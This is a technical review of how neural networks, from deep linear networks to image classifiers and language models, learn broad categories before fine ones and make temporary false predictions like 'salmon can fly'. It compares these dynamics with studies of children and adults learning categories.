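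When a network's first-layer weights start much larger than its second-layer weights, they change little relative to their size. They keep the hidden-layer representations of the items nearly at right angles to one another, and the second layer learns on its own, much as a shallow network would. Researchers call this lazy learning, as opposed to rich learning, where the hidden layer takes on the structure of the task.

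A large second layer works equally well if it already lines up with the data. Otherwise it can fail when there are fewer hidden units than outputs. If the salmon's network had four hidden units instead of 16, a random second layer could at first produce only combinations of four feature patterns, which would not usually include the correct answers. Dominé and colleagues show that such a network, with as many hidden units as inputs and more outputs than either, starts with lazy learning and switches to rich learning after a delay. They also caution that the results for linear networks do not carry over directly to nonlinear ones. *Get rich quick* (2024) examines how a large second layer can speed up feature learning in nonlinear networks.

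*Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge* (Braun, Dominé and colleagues, 2022) solves the equations for a wide class of starting weights. When both layers start with large random weights, the error falls quickly and exponentially, and the hidden layer has no category structure. If the large weights are balanced between the layers, the error falls just as fast, but the hidden layer ends up with the same category structure as after training from small weights. A smooth error curve is therefore weak evidence that a network has not grouped its items by category. It is also weak evidence about single predictions, because these start far from zero when the weights are large.

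With initial weights of intermediate size, Braun and colleagues find another temporary error. An input pattern can begin partly connected to the wrong output pattern, and training first strengthens this connection and then removes it. This can happen even between two modes with equal singular values, where the theory of separate modes predicts no illusion. With small initial weights, the connection stays near zero throughout training.

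### Knowledge from earlier training

A network that has learned something wrong can take longer to correct it than a new network takes to learn the right answer. Braun and colleagues train a deep linear network on a hierarchy of living things and then swap two neighbouring items, such as the two fish. In the exact solution, the mode that separates them shrinks to zero and stays there.

Suppose a network first learns that the salmon flies and the canary swims, and then trains on the correct four-item table. The canary–salmon mode has to change sign. As its strength in the old direction falls from 1 to 0, the prediction that the salmon flies falls from 1 to one half. At that point the gradient vanishes because the mode has no strength left in either layer. In simulations, numerical noise moves the network off this point only after a long delay. Shallow networks do not slow down in this way.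 According to Dominé and colleagues, deep networks with unequal layers (c ≠ 0) do not either, because their path avoids the point where training stalls.

Related knowledge does not necessarily help either. When Braun and colleagues retrained their network on a new set of features, such as a colour hierarchy with the same tree structure, it learned no faster than a network that started with random weights of similar size.

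### ReLU networks and other architectures

Most networks in use are nonlinear. A common nonlinear unit, the ReLU, passes on positive values and outputs zero for negative ones. For any one input, a ReLU network is therefore a linear network made up of its active units. *Make Haste Slowly* uses this to replace a ReLU network with linear pathways that switch on and off. Each pathway has its own set of modes for the data it receives.

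In the paper's main task, a network predicts the features of each object in three contexts. Some features form a hierarchy and apply in every context, while others apply in only one. Four pathways reproduce the training curve of a ReLU network with one hidden layer. One is always active and learns the average over the contexts, and each of the other three is active in two contexts. Because no pathway is active in only one context, the contextual pathways also predict features in contexts where those features do not apply, and other pathways have to cancel these errors. Such a network could predict that an object has the average properties of its category and also the object's own average properties across contexts.

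A second ReLU layer makes the timing less regular. Across 100 runs, the total error followed different curves because the pathways aligned with the data at different times. In a typical run, the shared pathway became active around epoch 500 and the contextual ones only around epoch 12,000. The method is also limited in practice because, although an equivalent set of pathways always exists, a large set is as hard to interpret as the original units.

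*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) gives a more general account of learning in stages. A saddle is a setting of the weights at which the gradient is zero, although small changes in some directions would lower the error. Zhang and colleagues prove that any setting with zero gradient in a narrow network also gives one in a wider network. For example, adding a unit with zero weights leaves the predictions unchanged, and the new unit receives no gradient. Training from small weights can therefore pass near a series of saddles, each equivalent to a narrower network, and bring one or a few more units into use each time. The error curve stays flat for long stretches because training leaves these saddles slowly.

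The result on resting points covers fully connected, convolutional and attention layers, but the cause of the learning stages differs between architectures. In linear networks, the stages come from the data's unequal singular values. Making these values equal removes every plateau except the first, which also removes the delay in which illusory correlations arise. In linear self-attention, a simplified form of the mechanism in language models, the stages come from random differences between the units' initial weights. Plateaus therefore remain even when the corresponding data values are equal. Adding attention heads shortens these plateaus, whereas adding hidden units to a linear network that already has enough makes little difference.

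Networks with large random weights generally skip the saddles. Networks of tanh units, which have an S-shaped response, begin like linear ones but probably do not later reach the saddles in general. Zhang and colleagues analyse the dynamics in detail only for two-layer networks, partly with heuristic arguments, and rely on simulations for deeper ones. They measure simplicity by the number of units in use, so a further step is needed to show that each new unit in a large nonlinear network corresponds to a finer category.

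### How a passing error becomes permanent

With two hidden units, the four-item network can hold only the two strongest modes, so its prediction for "salmon can fly" settles at 0.5. With one unit, it would settle at 0.25. With three units, the outcome depends on the initial weights, because the canary–salmon and oak–rose modes are equally strong and the network has room for only one more mode. A network that learns to separate the canary from the salmon still predicts 0.5 for "rose has bark", while one that separates the oak from the rose still predicts 0.5 for "salmon can fly". The network can also learn a mixture of the two modes, and in every case the two false predictions add up to 0.5. Narrow sparse autoencoders have a similar shortage of units.

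For a wider network, the two-unit solution is one of the saddles that Zhang and colleagues describe, so stopping training on the plateau gives nearly the same predictions as having too few units. If the modes start at a strength of 0.00000001, the total squared error falls from 12 to 1.95 by time 7, but the false prediction is then 0.49. The canary–salmon mode is not half learned until time 9.2. A rule that ends training once the error has almost stopped falling could easily end it on this plateau.

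Weight decay can keep the error in place even in a network with enough units and unlimited time. It adds a penalty for large weights to the quantity that training minimises. For a single mode in a deep linear network, with penalty γ on both layers, that quantity is

½(s − pq)² + ½γ(p² + q²)

At the minimum, the two layers are equal and the mode's strength is s − γ, or zero if s is smaller than γ. Every mode loses the same amount, so the weakest loses the largest share. With γ = 0.5, the all-items mode loses 19 percent of its strength, the animal–plant mode 29 percent and the canary–salmon mode 50 percent. The positive contributions to "salmon can fly" then add up to 0.38 and the negative one is −0.25, which leaves 0.13. At γ = 1, the canary–salmon mode disappears, and the network gives both the canary and the salmon a value of 0.26 for "can fly".

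The same kind of penalty on a shallow network with uncorrelated inputs divides every prediction by 1 + γ, so the canary's prediction for flying falls to 0.67 and the salmon's stays at 0. When the inputs overlap, the shallow network instead keeps a fraction k/(k + γ) of each mode. This again shrinks the finest distinctions the most, and the salmon's prediction for flying settles at 0.11.

| Network | "Canary can fly" | "Salmon can fly" |
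|---|---|---|
| Deep, fully trained | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Deep, stopped at time 3.4 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Deep, two hidden units | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Deep, penalty 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Deep, penalty 1 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Shallow, penalty 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Shallow, penalty 0.5, overlapping inputs | 0.78 | 0.11 |

All the values in the table are calculations for the four-item data. The early-stopped network starts from a strength of 0.0001.

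Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, study the uneven shrinkage that such a penalty causes when inputs vary more in some directions than in others. They train a network with a single output for one gradient step, then fit a penalised model to its hidden features. Compared with a model fitted before the step, every prediction is larger by the same factor. This rescaling offsets some of the shrinkage but cannot bring a false prediction back to zero.

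### Whether the category average is a mistake

A network that predicts the category average is arguably doing the right thing, because one half is its best guess as long as it cannot tell the canary from the salmon. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* finds that people, linear networks and convolutional image networks all begin a hierarchical task with answers biased towards the average label. The bias seems to be briefer in shallow linear networks than in deep ones.

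The objection is right about facts missing from the training data. Dominé and colleagues train a network on a hierarchy, then teach it a new feature for one item only. If the hidden layer has learned the categories, the network extends the feature to related items. In the four-item network, if a new feature were learned for the canary alone, through the output weights, its calculated value would be 0.37 for the salmon and 0.14 for each plant. Extending the feature to the salmon is a sensible guess if nobody has recorded whether the salmon has it. The guess comes from the same overlap in the hidden layer that makes the network associate the salmon with flying.

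In Bhandarkar and Hanin's model, features learned in one step can improve predictions on new data if the inputs vary strongly in a direction relevant to the target. Without such a direction, predictions from these features are never better than those of a well-tuned penalised model that uses the original inputs.

However, the training data include whether the salmon can fly. Every epoch includes the salmon with a 0 for "can fly", and the input identifies the salmon unambiguously. Half the animals in the table can fly, but the network's task here is to predict whether the salmon can.

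A lack of data or capacity also cannot explain the error in the original simulation. The deep network had 176 weights and made the error on the same four examples that a shallow network with 28 weights learned without making it. The deep network's 16 hidden units were more than enough to separate the two animals, but it had not yet learned to separate them. A network with only two hidden units does lack the capacity to do better than one half, but its prediction about the salmon is still wrong.

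## Simulated networks and human learners

The example of children who, when asked, say that worms have bones comes from the developmental psychologist Susan Carey. *Semantic Cognition* (Rogers and McClelland, 2003) describes her 1985 finding that children's answers to such questions change dramatically between the ages of 3 and 10. Carey interpreted the change as a sign that children replace one informal theory with another.

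A network that predicts that a salmon can fly receives the correct answer in every epoch. A child who thinks worms have bones, however, cannot see inside a worm and has probably never heard that it lacks them, so the child may simply be guessing from what most animals are like.

Rochel Gelman reported a case in 1990 that comes closer to contradicting the evidence. Children looked at pictures and explained why each thing could or could not move up and down a hill by itself. They ignored the feet on a statue, and they said that an echidna had feet, which is true of the animal, although none were visible in its picture.

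### Rival explanations

Gelman suggested that children are predisposed to attribute an animal's movement to parts that make movement possible, and so infer that it has feet. Her suggestion belongs to the theory-theory, a family of views in which informal causal theories guide what people believe about objects. In an older type of model, which needs no causal knowledge, the child classifies the unfamiliar echidna as an animal and infers that it has the properties stored for that category.

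Rogers and McClelland object that nobody has said how a theory is stored in memory or how it affects learning. They propose that the errors come from similarity. A network that represents two things alike will give them similar properties, without a stored category or a theory.

Some evidence seems to favour causal knowledge. Ahn, Marsh and Luhmann (2002) described birds to people using pairs of features that were equally correlated across known birds. People judged a bird more typical when they saw a causal link between the paired features, such as living near the ocean and eating fish. Rogers and McClelland reply that causally linked features may also be correlated with many other features. They trained a network on items with meaningless labels, where every feature was equally frequent. Some features formed large clusters, some formed isolated, perfectly correlated pairs, and some were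 scattered at random. The network learned the clustered features fastest and the scattered ones slowest.

Billman and Knutson (1996) found a similar preference in people who studied drawings of invented creatures. People relied more on two correlated features when those features belonged to a larger cluster, even though the correlation between them was the same in both conditions. The causal account may still be right, but this result can be explained without it. Clusters also contribute to false associations, because a network that learns a cluster quickly will extend it to items that lack one of its features.

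### A pine tree with leaves

Rogers and McClelland tested their explanation on a nonlinear network that David Rumelhart had designed. Its input is an item and a relation, such as "pine" and "has", and its outputs are all the properties that could complete the statement. The training items were trees, flowers, birds, fish and five land animals.

For the echidna, they stopped training after 3,000 epochs, well before the network had fully learned its data, to match the children's young age. They then introduced a new object with a single known property, fur. They kept the weights fixed and adjusted the object's hidden representation until the network produced "has fur". With that representation, the network also predicted that the object had legs and could move, like the familiar furry animals.

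This simulation reproduces the children's answer under slightly different conditions. The network had no information about the new object's legs, whereas the children saw a picture without visible feet. The simulation also does not cover the explanation the children gave. Rogers and McClelland acknowledge that citing feet as the reason for movement seems to require some causal knowledge, and they treat that problem separately.

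The second test does involve a contradiction, since the pine was the only plant in the training set without leaves. By epoch 1,500 the network had received 150 corrections on this point, yet it still strongly predicted that the pine had leaves. It already answered correctly about properties the pine shared with its neighbours. The false prediction faded later, as the pine's hidden representation moved away from those of the other plants.

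The pine is a more extreme case than the salmon. The salmon's false value approaches one half, but the pine takes on the average for the plants, which is close to 1 because nearly all of them have leaves.

The same network made the opposite error about the canary, the only animal that could sing. At epoch 1,500, the network showed no tendency to predict singing, despite repeated training on the correct answer. It learned this true association late for the same reason: the canary's representation was still too close to those of animals that could not sing.

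In 2008, commentators on the book argued that learning statistics alone cannot produce real semantic knowledge. The simulation shows that false attributions can arise without a causal theory, but it does not settle that dispute. The simulation with the clearest contradiction has no matching observation in children because no child was tested on pine trees.

*Extending a Mathematical Theory of the Emergence of Knowledge from the Experience* (Jones and McClelland, 2025) describes a repeat of the pine test with a very small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The network had one attention head, the component that lets earlier words influence a prediction. Jones and McClelland turned a data set of eight living things into 92 short sentences, such as "robin has wings", and trained the network to predict the last word of each.

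The network first learned to use only the relation, so after "has" it predicted the words that most often follow "has", whatever the item. It then learned to use the item as well, starting with the strongest distinctions. Its prediction of "leaves" after "pine has" rose, then started to fall as the mode separating the pine from the oak began to grow.

Jones and McClelland also compared the network's representations of the eight items with those in ten pretrained language models, and the similarities among the items had an average correlation of 0.73. Because the comparison used models that had finished training, it gives no evidence that large models predicted leaves for pines earlier in training.

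### Five learning rules on one data set

All these networks learned by gradient descent, which may not be how brains learn. Cao, Summerfield and Saxe therefore varied the learning rule and kept the data fixed in *Characterizing emergent representations in a space of candidate learning rules* (2020). Their linear network had one hidden layer of 32 units and learned 15 properties of eight plants and animals. Each item had its own input unit, and the initial weights had a standard deviation of 10⁻¹⁰.

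Two numbers define each rule. The first, γ, is the strength of feedback from the output to the hidden layer. The first layer changes as in gradient descent, while the feedback adds a term to the change in the second:

ΔW₂ = λ[(y − ŷ)(W₁x)ᵀ + γ(yyᵀ − ŷŷᵀ)W₂]

As γ approaches 0, the added term vanishes and the rule becomes gradient descent. With γ = 1, the rule is contrastive Hebbian learning, which compares the network's activity during its own prediction with its activity when the outputs are held at the correct values. With γ = −1, the feedback inhibits the hidden layer. Cao and colleagues call this quasi-predictive coding, after theories in which higher layers of the brain cancel the activity they can predict.

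The second number, η, adds a Hebbian term to the first layer. A positive η strengthens connections between units that are active together, regardless of the correct answer. A negative η makes the rule anti-Hebbian, which weakens those connections.

To measure illusory correlation, Cao and colleagues took an item and a property it did not have, and summed the network's false prediction of that property over all of training. The errors appeared under gradient descent and learning rules close to it, roughly the same rules under which the network learned broad categories before fine ones. These include contrastive Hebbian learning and moderate amounts of the other three rules. They exclude very strong Hebbian learning, although it still brings the training error to zero.

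The equations explain much of this pattern. While a mode is still weak, its strength in each layer grows like exp(rt), where a short calculation with time constant 1 gives

r = s(γs + √(γ²s² + 4))/2

For the eight-item tree with singular values of √15, √7, √3 and 1, the growth rates are:

| Distinction | Singular value | Quasi-predictive coding (γ = −1) | Gradient descent (γ → 0) | Contrastive Hebbian (γ = 1) |
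|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all items) | 3.87 | 0.94 | 3.87 | 15.94 |
| Animals and plants | 2.65 | 0.89 | 2.65 | 7.89 |
| Groups within each | 1.73 | 0.79 | 1.73 | 3.79 |
| Siblings | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.62 |

Under gradient descent, the strongest mode grows 3.9 times as fast as the weakest. The ratio is 9.9 under contrastive Hebbian learning and 1.5 under quasi-predictive coding, where γ = −1 limits every mode's growth rate to at most 1. The calculation agrees with a training run that Cao and colleagues plotted, in which quasi-predictive coding learned every level except the finest at about the same time. Because the finest level is still learned last, the network could still make a false prediction about a sibling.

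Strong Hebbian learning avoids the error in another way. Each item activates a single input unit, so the inputs contain no category structure that a Hebbian rule could extract. The rule scales each hidden unit's small random weight vector to length 1 without changing its direction. With 32 hidden units and eight items, the calculated cosine similarity between two items' hidden activities then typically has a magnitude of about 0.16, whether or not the items are siblings. The result is lazy learning, as in a network whose first-layer weights start out large. Cao and colleagues also observe this in their simulations, where the network learns quickly and its hidden layer does not reflect the hierarchy.

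A network whose hidden layer does not represent categories cannot extend a new property from the oak to the pine. Under gradient descent, the network in the study extended new properties along the hierarchy, as children do. With γ = 1 and a slight anti-Hebbian term, the network came to represent siblings as opposites, and its predictions about new properties did not follow the hierarchy even at the end of training.

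Strong anti-Hebbian learning separated only the broad categories in the training time that the other rules needed, so it had not reached zero error. Departing from gradient descent therefore does not always remove the error by speeding up learning.

Cao and colleagues use children's false beliefs to narrow down which learning rules the brain might use. These beliefs cannot single out gradient descent, because a range of rules is consistent with them. The constraint also depends on the task. The researchers note that Hebbian learning could proceed from broad to fine distinctions if the inputs themselves had a hierarchical structure, as the appearance of real animals does.

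### Adults learning about planets

When children answer a question about worms, they draw on years of experience that researchers have no record of. Experiments with invented material let researchers control what people have seen and reduce the influence of background knowledge. That influence can be large. Murphy and Allopenna (1994) found that people learned an invented vehicle's features much better when the features made sense together, such as runners, thick insulation and a tank of antifreeze on a vehicle for the Arctic.

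In *Learning Dynamics of Semantic Knowledge in Humans and Neural Networks*, Rubruck, Saxe and Summerfield (2023) taught 49 adults the properties of planets. On each trial, a participant saw a planet, chose three properties and then saw the correct answer. The properties formed a three-level hierarchy. Over eight blocks of trials, participants were most accurate at the top level, where they came close to perfect.

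Accuracy differed strongly between levels (F(2, 96) = 98.87, p < 0.0001) and improved over the blocks (F(7, 336) = 41.64, p < 0.0001). The interaction between level and block was not significant (reported p = 0.067). The reported F value of 0.251 is far too small for that p, so one of the two is probably a misprint. Either way, the study offers good evidence that people knew the broad properties better, but weaker evidence that the timing of improvement differed between levels.

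The researchers then trained linear and ReLU networks on a matching task with four items and seven properties. The variance of the initial weights ranged from 1 down to 0.00001. They divided training into eight parts and compared each part with a block of human answers by measuring the distance between a table of people's choices and a table of the network's predictions. Networks with small initial weights, which in theory learn in stages and produce illusory correlations, came closest to the human data.

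The resemblance does not show that people made the same errors as the networks. Rubruck and colleagues report accuracy at each level and the overall distance, but not how often people gave a planet the special property of its sibling. Someone who has learned only the broad properties still has to press three buttons, so a wrong choice for the last one may be a guess. If people held an illusory belief, they would choose the sibling's property more often than other wrong properties, and this preference would rise and then fall.

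Frequency is another possible explanation. In the four-item task, people could learn the top-level property first just because it is correct for every item. The simulation with meaningless labels avoided this problem by making all features equally frequent.

### The average answer comes first

In a later experiment, the same group studied false choices directly. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* examines the first stage of learning, when a learner gives the average of all the training answers regardless of the input.

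The task had eight planets with three labels each, shown to people as pictures of plants. This fits a tree with two labels at the top, four in the middle and eight at the bottom. The average answer is then 1/2 for each top label, 1/4 for each middle label and 1/8 for each bottom label. The researchers measured the true-negative rate, which is how well a learner rejects labels that do not apply. A learner who gives only the average answer would have a rate of 0.5 at the top, 0.75 in the middle and 0.875 at the bottom. Early reliance on the average should appear as a drop in the true-negative rate at the top level.

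Among linear networks, only those with bias terms showed this drop. A bias in the first layer acts like an extra input unit that is on for every planet. It strengthens the mode that all items share, so the network learns this mode before any distinction between planets. Without the bias, the shared mode and the split between the two halves of the tree have the same singular value here, √7, so their contributions to a wrong top label cancel. A bias in the output layer works even faster, because small weights elsewhere do not slow its growth.

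The researchers also trained convolutional networks, which are designed for images, on the same task, replacing the eight planets with eight classes of handwritten digits. These networks also moved towards the average answer, even without bias terms. The effect disappeared when they placed each class of digit in its own region of a larger image, so that the classes no longer overlapped. Ordinary digit images have so much in common that the shared part acts like a bias. The researchers found similar overlap in photographs of objects and faces.

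In the human experiment, ten people trained for three days, with eight blocks of 22 trials a day. After a mistake, they had to repeat the trial until they chose the right labels. Like the networks, they first became worse at rejecting wrong top-level labels. The true-negative rate depended on the day (F(2, 18) = 57.22, p < 0.0001), the level (F(2, 18) = 6.25, p = 0.033) and their interaction (F(4, 36) = 9.80, p = 0.0056). A second group of 46 people, recruited online, learned more slowly but showed the same pattern.

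These tests use averages over whole days, so they do not test the early drop, which is visible only in the learning curves. People pressed three buttons, while the networks gave a number for every label. To compare the two, the researchers sampled three labels at random from each network's output, favouring those with higher values.

When people choose a wrong label for a planet early in training, the error is closer to an illusory correlation than their high accuracy on broad properties is, because the feedback makes clear that the planet never has that label. But this error corresponds to the stage at which the network's prediction for the salmon is near 1/4, before the network has learned any categories. It is not evidence that people later give a planet the average properties of its group.

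Pressing both top labels may not reflect a belief either, because it is a sensible bet even for someone who knows that one of them must be wrong. Participants earned a bonus point for each correct button on their first attempt. Someone who knows nothing about the planet can expect 1.25 points from pressing both top labels and one middle label, but only 0.875 from pressing one label at each level.

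The researchers also cannot tell whether the human bias comes from something like a bias term or from similarities between the pictures of planets. They note that the shallow networks' brief bias appears closer to the human curves than the deep networks' longer one, although the time scales are hard to compare. A shallow network can thus match this part of human learning without the mechanism that makes a deep network associate salmon with flying.

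### Exceptions to a rule

*Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest human counterpart to the pine tree. In the first experiment, 207 people learned to classify eight drawings of bugs as good or bad. The bugs varied in three features with two values each. One feature, such as wing shape, predicted the right answer for six bugs and the wrong one for the other two.

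One group of 63 people saw all the bugs in random order, in five blocks of 48 trials. In the first block, they were right about the exceptions only 44 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 39 to 48). People who had merely not learned the exceptions yet should have scored 50 percent, the same as random guessing, so the lower score indicates that some of them applied the rule to bugs that break it.

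By the third block, the simple rule best fitted the answers of 48 percent of this group, and the rule with its exceptions best fitted those of 25 percent. At the final test, 30 percent still followed the simple rule and the false association behind it. They had seen each exception about 30 times, always with the correct answer.

Response times support the same conclusion. In the first two blocks, people answered about as quickly for the exceptions as for the other bugs. From the third block on, they took roughly 8 to 11 percent longer for the exceptions, as expected if they had begun to treat those bugs as special cases.

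The researchers trained one ReLU network for each participant, using the same bugs in the same order that the participant saw them. Accuracy on the exceptions fell below chance in all 63 networks of the random-order group and later recovered. The hidden-layer representations of the exceptions were at first mixed in with those of the bugs that followed the rule, and separated from them as the networks learned the exceptions.

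Part of the resemblance comes from fitting, since Rubruck and colleagues chose the learning rate, the noise in the hidden layer and a rate of random lapses to match average human accuracy. The drop in accuracy on the exceptions also did not depend on depth alone. The bugs share visible features, and this overlap in the inputs can mislead even a shallow network. No weighted sum of the three features classifies all eight bugs correctly, so a network without a nonlinear hidden layer would never learn the exceptions.

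A second experiment, with 1,027 people, varied what participants learned before the main task. Some learned to classify other bugs by a single feature, and the rest learned a rule that required two features together. Those who had practised with one feature showed a stronger bias towards the simple rule in the main task. They also improved more on the exceptions than the other group did when training began with rule-following bugs and gradually added the exceptions.

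The networks showed the same difference in benefit, and the researchers tested its cause by freezing the hidden layer so that only the output weights could change. Earlier practice then no longer affected how much the training order helped, so the effect in the networks depends on changes in the hidden layer. No comparable intervention is possible in people, whose internal representations the researchers could only infer from response times.

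## Image classifiers and language models during training

Image classifiers and language models also tend to learn general patterns before specific ones, but this alone does not mean that they temporarily make false predictions such as "salmon can fly". A deep linear network learns broad distinctions before fine ones, predicts category averages, and makes false predictions that strengthen and then fade. These three effects occur together in that network, but researchers need to measure each one separately in larger networks.

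### Superclasses and classes of photographs

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, such as "tabby cat". The classes come from WordNet, a database of word meanings that places terms under broader ones, called hypernyms, such as "bulldog" under "dog" and "dog" under "animal". *Hypernym Bias* (Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin, 2025) used this hierarchy to follow image classifiers through training.

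The researchers trained each network on the 1,000 classes alone and measured both class accuracy, which counts only exact answers, and superclass accuracy, which also counts a wrong class if it belongs to the same broad group. For example, mistaking a tabby for another kind of cat counts as correct under superclass accuracy because both are animals. The main comparison used three superclasses, with 398 classes of animals, 522 of artefacts and 80 of everything else.

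With only three groups, a network will often hit the right one by luck. Malashin and colleagues therefore made a second set of three groups with the same sizes but randomly chosen members. If a network gets the class right with probability p, its expected accuracy on the random groups is

p + (1 − p)(0.522² + 0.398² + 0.080²) = p + 0.44(1 − p)

This is class accuracy rescaled to show how quickly superclass accuracy would rise if the network's mistakes were unrelated to categories.

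The final accuracies were as follows, in percent. The last column is calculated from the first two.

| Network | Class | Superclass | Random group | Wrong answers within the right superclass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.0 | 97.7 | 87.6 | 89 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8 | 96.3 | 83.0 | 88 |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.6 | 97.1 | 86.3 | 88 |
| MobileNet-V3 | 75.6 | 97.2 | 86.3 | 89 |

ViT-B/16 is a transformer and the other three are convolutional networks. In all four, superclass accuracy approached its final value much sooner than random-group accuracy did. Malashin and colleagues measured the gap by counting the epochs until ResNet-50 reached 95 percent of its best accuracy for each grouping:

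| Grouping | Real superclasses | Random groups |
|---|---|---|
| All classes, 3 groups | 6 | 64 |
| All classes, 7 groups | 25 | 109 |
| All classes, 72 groups of uneven size | 31 | 114 |
| Animals only, 2 groups | 6 | 46 |
| Animals only, 7 groups | 20 | 109 |
| Animals only, 18 groups | 48 | 114 |

The target, 95 percent of the best accuracy, was also higher for the real superclasses. For three groups, it was about 93 percent for the real superclasses and 83 percent for the random ones. Within the animals, finer groupings took longer to learn, as broad-to-fine learning predicts. A larger network did not learn the broad groups sooner. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 both needed 31 epochs for the 72 real groups, although ResNet-18 needed only 88 for the random groups.

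The researchers found a weaker version of the same pattern in CIFAR-100, a set of small images with 20 superclasses of five classes each. They also tested a language model on encyclopaedia entries from DBPedia, sorted into 14 classes and five broader groups. The text evidence is less telling because the model had already learned from other text and may have known the categories.

### Where the order comes from in images

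The ImageNet training labels contain no hierarchy, so a tabby's label is no closer to another cat's than to a teapot's. The network must learn the broader categories from the photographs, where cats resemble one another. The results are good evidence that practical networks learn broad distinctions before fine ones, but they only weakly support the claim that depth causes this order, because overlapping inputs can lead even a shallow linear network to learn broad distinctions first.

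Malashin and colleagues offer a similar explanation: classes in the same superclass share visual features, so the network trains on those features more often. They tested two alternatives and found no support for either. One was that lower layers, which settle earlier in training, are enough to recognise superclasses, but higher layers did better on both superclasses and classes. The other was that early superclass recognition depends less on fine image detail than class recognition does, but it did not.

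The hierarchy also appeared in the network's internal features. The researchers measured the distance between each pair of classes in these features and compared it with the distance in WordNet. The correlation rose quickly in the first five epochs, peaked at about 0.6 in the upper layers midway through training, and then declined. A deep linear network trained on the four-item table keeps its categories to the end of training because its targets always include features that the animals share. Training a classifier on 1,000 separate labels does less to preserve these categories.

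Most of the classifiers' remaining mistakes are within the correct superclass. For ResNet-50, about 89 percent were, compared with the 44 percent expected by chance. Some of the misclassified photographs may be hard to tell apart, and the network never saw them in training, so the errors do not necessarily contradict its training data.

Confusion matrices, which count how often a network mistakes each class for every other, provide evidence that confusion between related classes rises and then falls during training. Malashin and colleagues plotted them for ResNet-50 after 1, 5 and 200 epochs. In the early matrices, mistakes cluster in blocks of related classes. An untrained network would produce no such blocks, because it cannot yet use the image, and a well-trained one makes far fewer mistakes. Confusion between related classes must therefore have grown and then shrunk overall. Three snapshots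 cannot show whether a particular mistake, such as one cat breed for another, also rose and fell.

### Language models and invented biographies

Language models learn facts about particular people in stages. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) observed this in *How do language models learn facts?*, using models trained on short biographies of fictional people. Each person has a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and current city. Each biography states the attributes in random order, one per sentence, and every sentence gives the person's name before the attribute's value.

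The researchers wrote 25 sentence patterns for each attribute. For each person, they used 20 in training and kept five for testing, so a model could not succeed by repeating a memorized sentence. Their main model was a transformer with 8 layers and 44 million parameters, not counting the word embeddings. In the standard run, they trained it on about two million biographies of 64,000 people, roughly 32 per person.

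Zucchet and colleagues calculated the lowest loss a model could reach without learning about specific individuals, so that they could identify when it starts to learn about them. For example, a model that has learned only the list of 100 possible majors should give each a probability of about 1/100, for a loss of ln 100, or 4.6. To get a lower loss on majors, the model would have to learn something about who studied what.

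Training went through three phases. The model quickly learned how common each attribute value was, and its loss fell to the level expected without knowledge of individual people. The loss then stayed there for a long time, and the model gave almost no correct answers. Finally, the model began to connect people with their own attributes. The same phases appeared with models of up to 400 million parameters, with different learning rates and batch sizes, and with a recurrent network in place of attention.

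### What holds the model on the plateau

The researchers varied the number of people from 4,000 to 256,000, and the plateau grew almost in proportion. They considered that the weights might be near a saddle, or that the model might need several biographies of the same person before it can tell that attributes belong to individuals. They took the near-proportional growth as support for the second explanation.

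The theory of deep linear networks predicts that the plateau grows more slowly with the number of people than it does in the transformer. Suppose a network has one input unit for each person and a fixed list of possible answers. The biographies of everyone who shares an answer train that answer's output weights, but only a person's own biographies train that person's input weights. The equation for a single mode then gives a plateau that grows with the square root of the number of people, up to a logarithmic factor. Four times as many people would make the plateau about twice as long in the linear network, but nearly four times as long in the transformer. Weak singular values are therefore unlikely to fully explain the transformer's plateau.

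Zucchet and colleagues looked for another cause in the model's attention layers. To recall a person's major, the model has to combine the parts of the name, look up what it has stored about that name, and pass the result to the position where it predicts the answer. Until attention connects that position to the name, correcting a wrong answer during training mostly changes how the model processes irrelevant words.

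They tested this with a method they call attention patching. They trained a reference model and saved it at several points. Then they restarted training from the same initial weights but replaced the new model's attention patterns with those of a saved reference model, so that only the rest of the network could learn. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. Patterns from later in the plateau generally helped more than earlier ones, so the reference model was making progress even though its loss was not falling.

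Attention patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model. At that stage, the reference model attended mainly to the words that identify the attribute, such as "holds a degree in", and little to the name. Attending to these words is enough to predict the average answer, but it slows the learning of individual answers. Jones and McClelland's tiny transformer similarly began by using only the relation "has" in "pine has", and not the subject "pine".

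The patching experiment is stronger evidence than the attention measurements because it tests how changing the attention patterns affects learning. But it does not show that the reference model's patterns carried out each step of the proposed lookup.

### The average over everyone

During the plateau, the model predicts the category average for each person, with the whole population as the category. Similarly, a network that has learned only the all-items mode predicts 1/4 for flying for all four items. Rubruck and colleagues found that people and small networks also rely on the average early in learning.

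For any one person, the probability of a wrong major rises and then falls, like the salmon's curve but on a smaller scale. An untrained model spreads its predictions over a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces, so the wrong major starts with a negligible probability. This rises to about 1/100 on the plateau and falls almost to zero once the model has learned the person's major. The training data contradict the wrong answer throughout, but with 100 equally common majors the model never gives one false answer a higher probability than another. If 90 percent of the people had studied statistics, the model on the plateau would give statistics a probability of about 0.9 for everyone, including those whose biographies name a different subject.

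The resemblance goes no further, because the data have only one level of grouping. Zucchet and colleagues drew each person's attributes independently and removed a link between employer and current city present in an earlier version, so people don't form smaller groups with similar attributes. The model can move from the overall average to individual facts, but the data have no category in between like "animal", which the prediction of 1/2 for the salmon was based on. Biographies in which most graduates of a university share a major could test whether the model passes through such an intermediate stage.

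### Common, rare and unseen people

In a second set of experiments, some people appeared more often than others. The i-th person's frequency was proportional to i^(−α), so α = 0 gave everyone equal frequency. A model that sees a few people often can develop the attention patterns for recall sooner, and those patterns also work for everyone else. The plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8. Greater inequality lengthened it again, probably because the model overfitted to the most common people.

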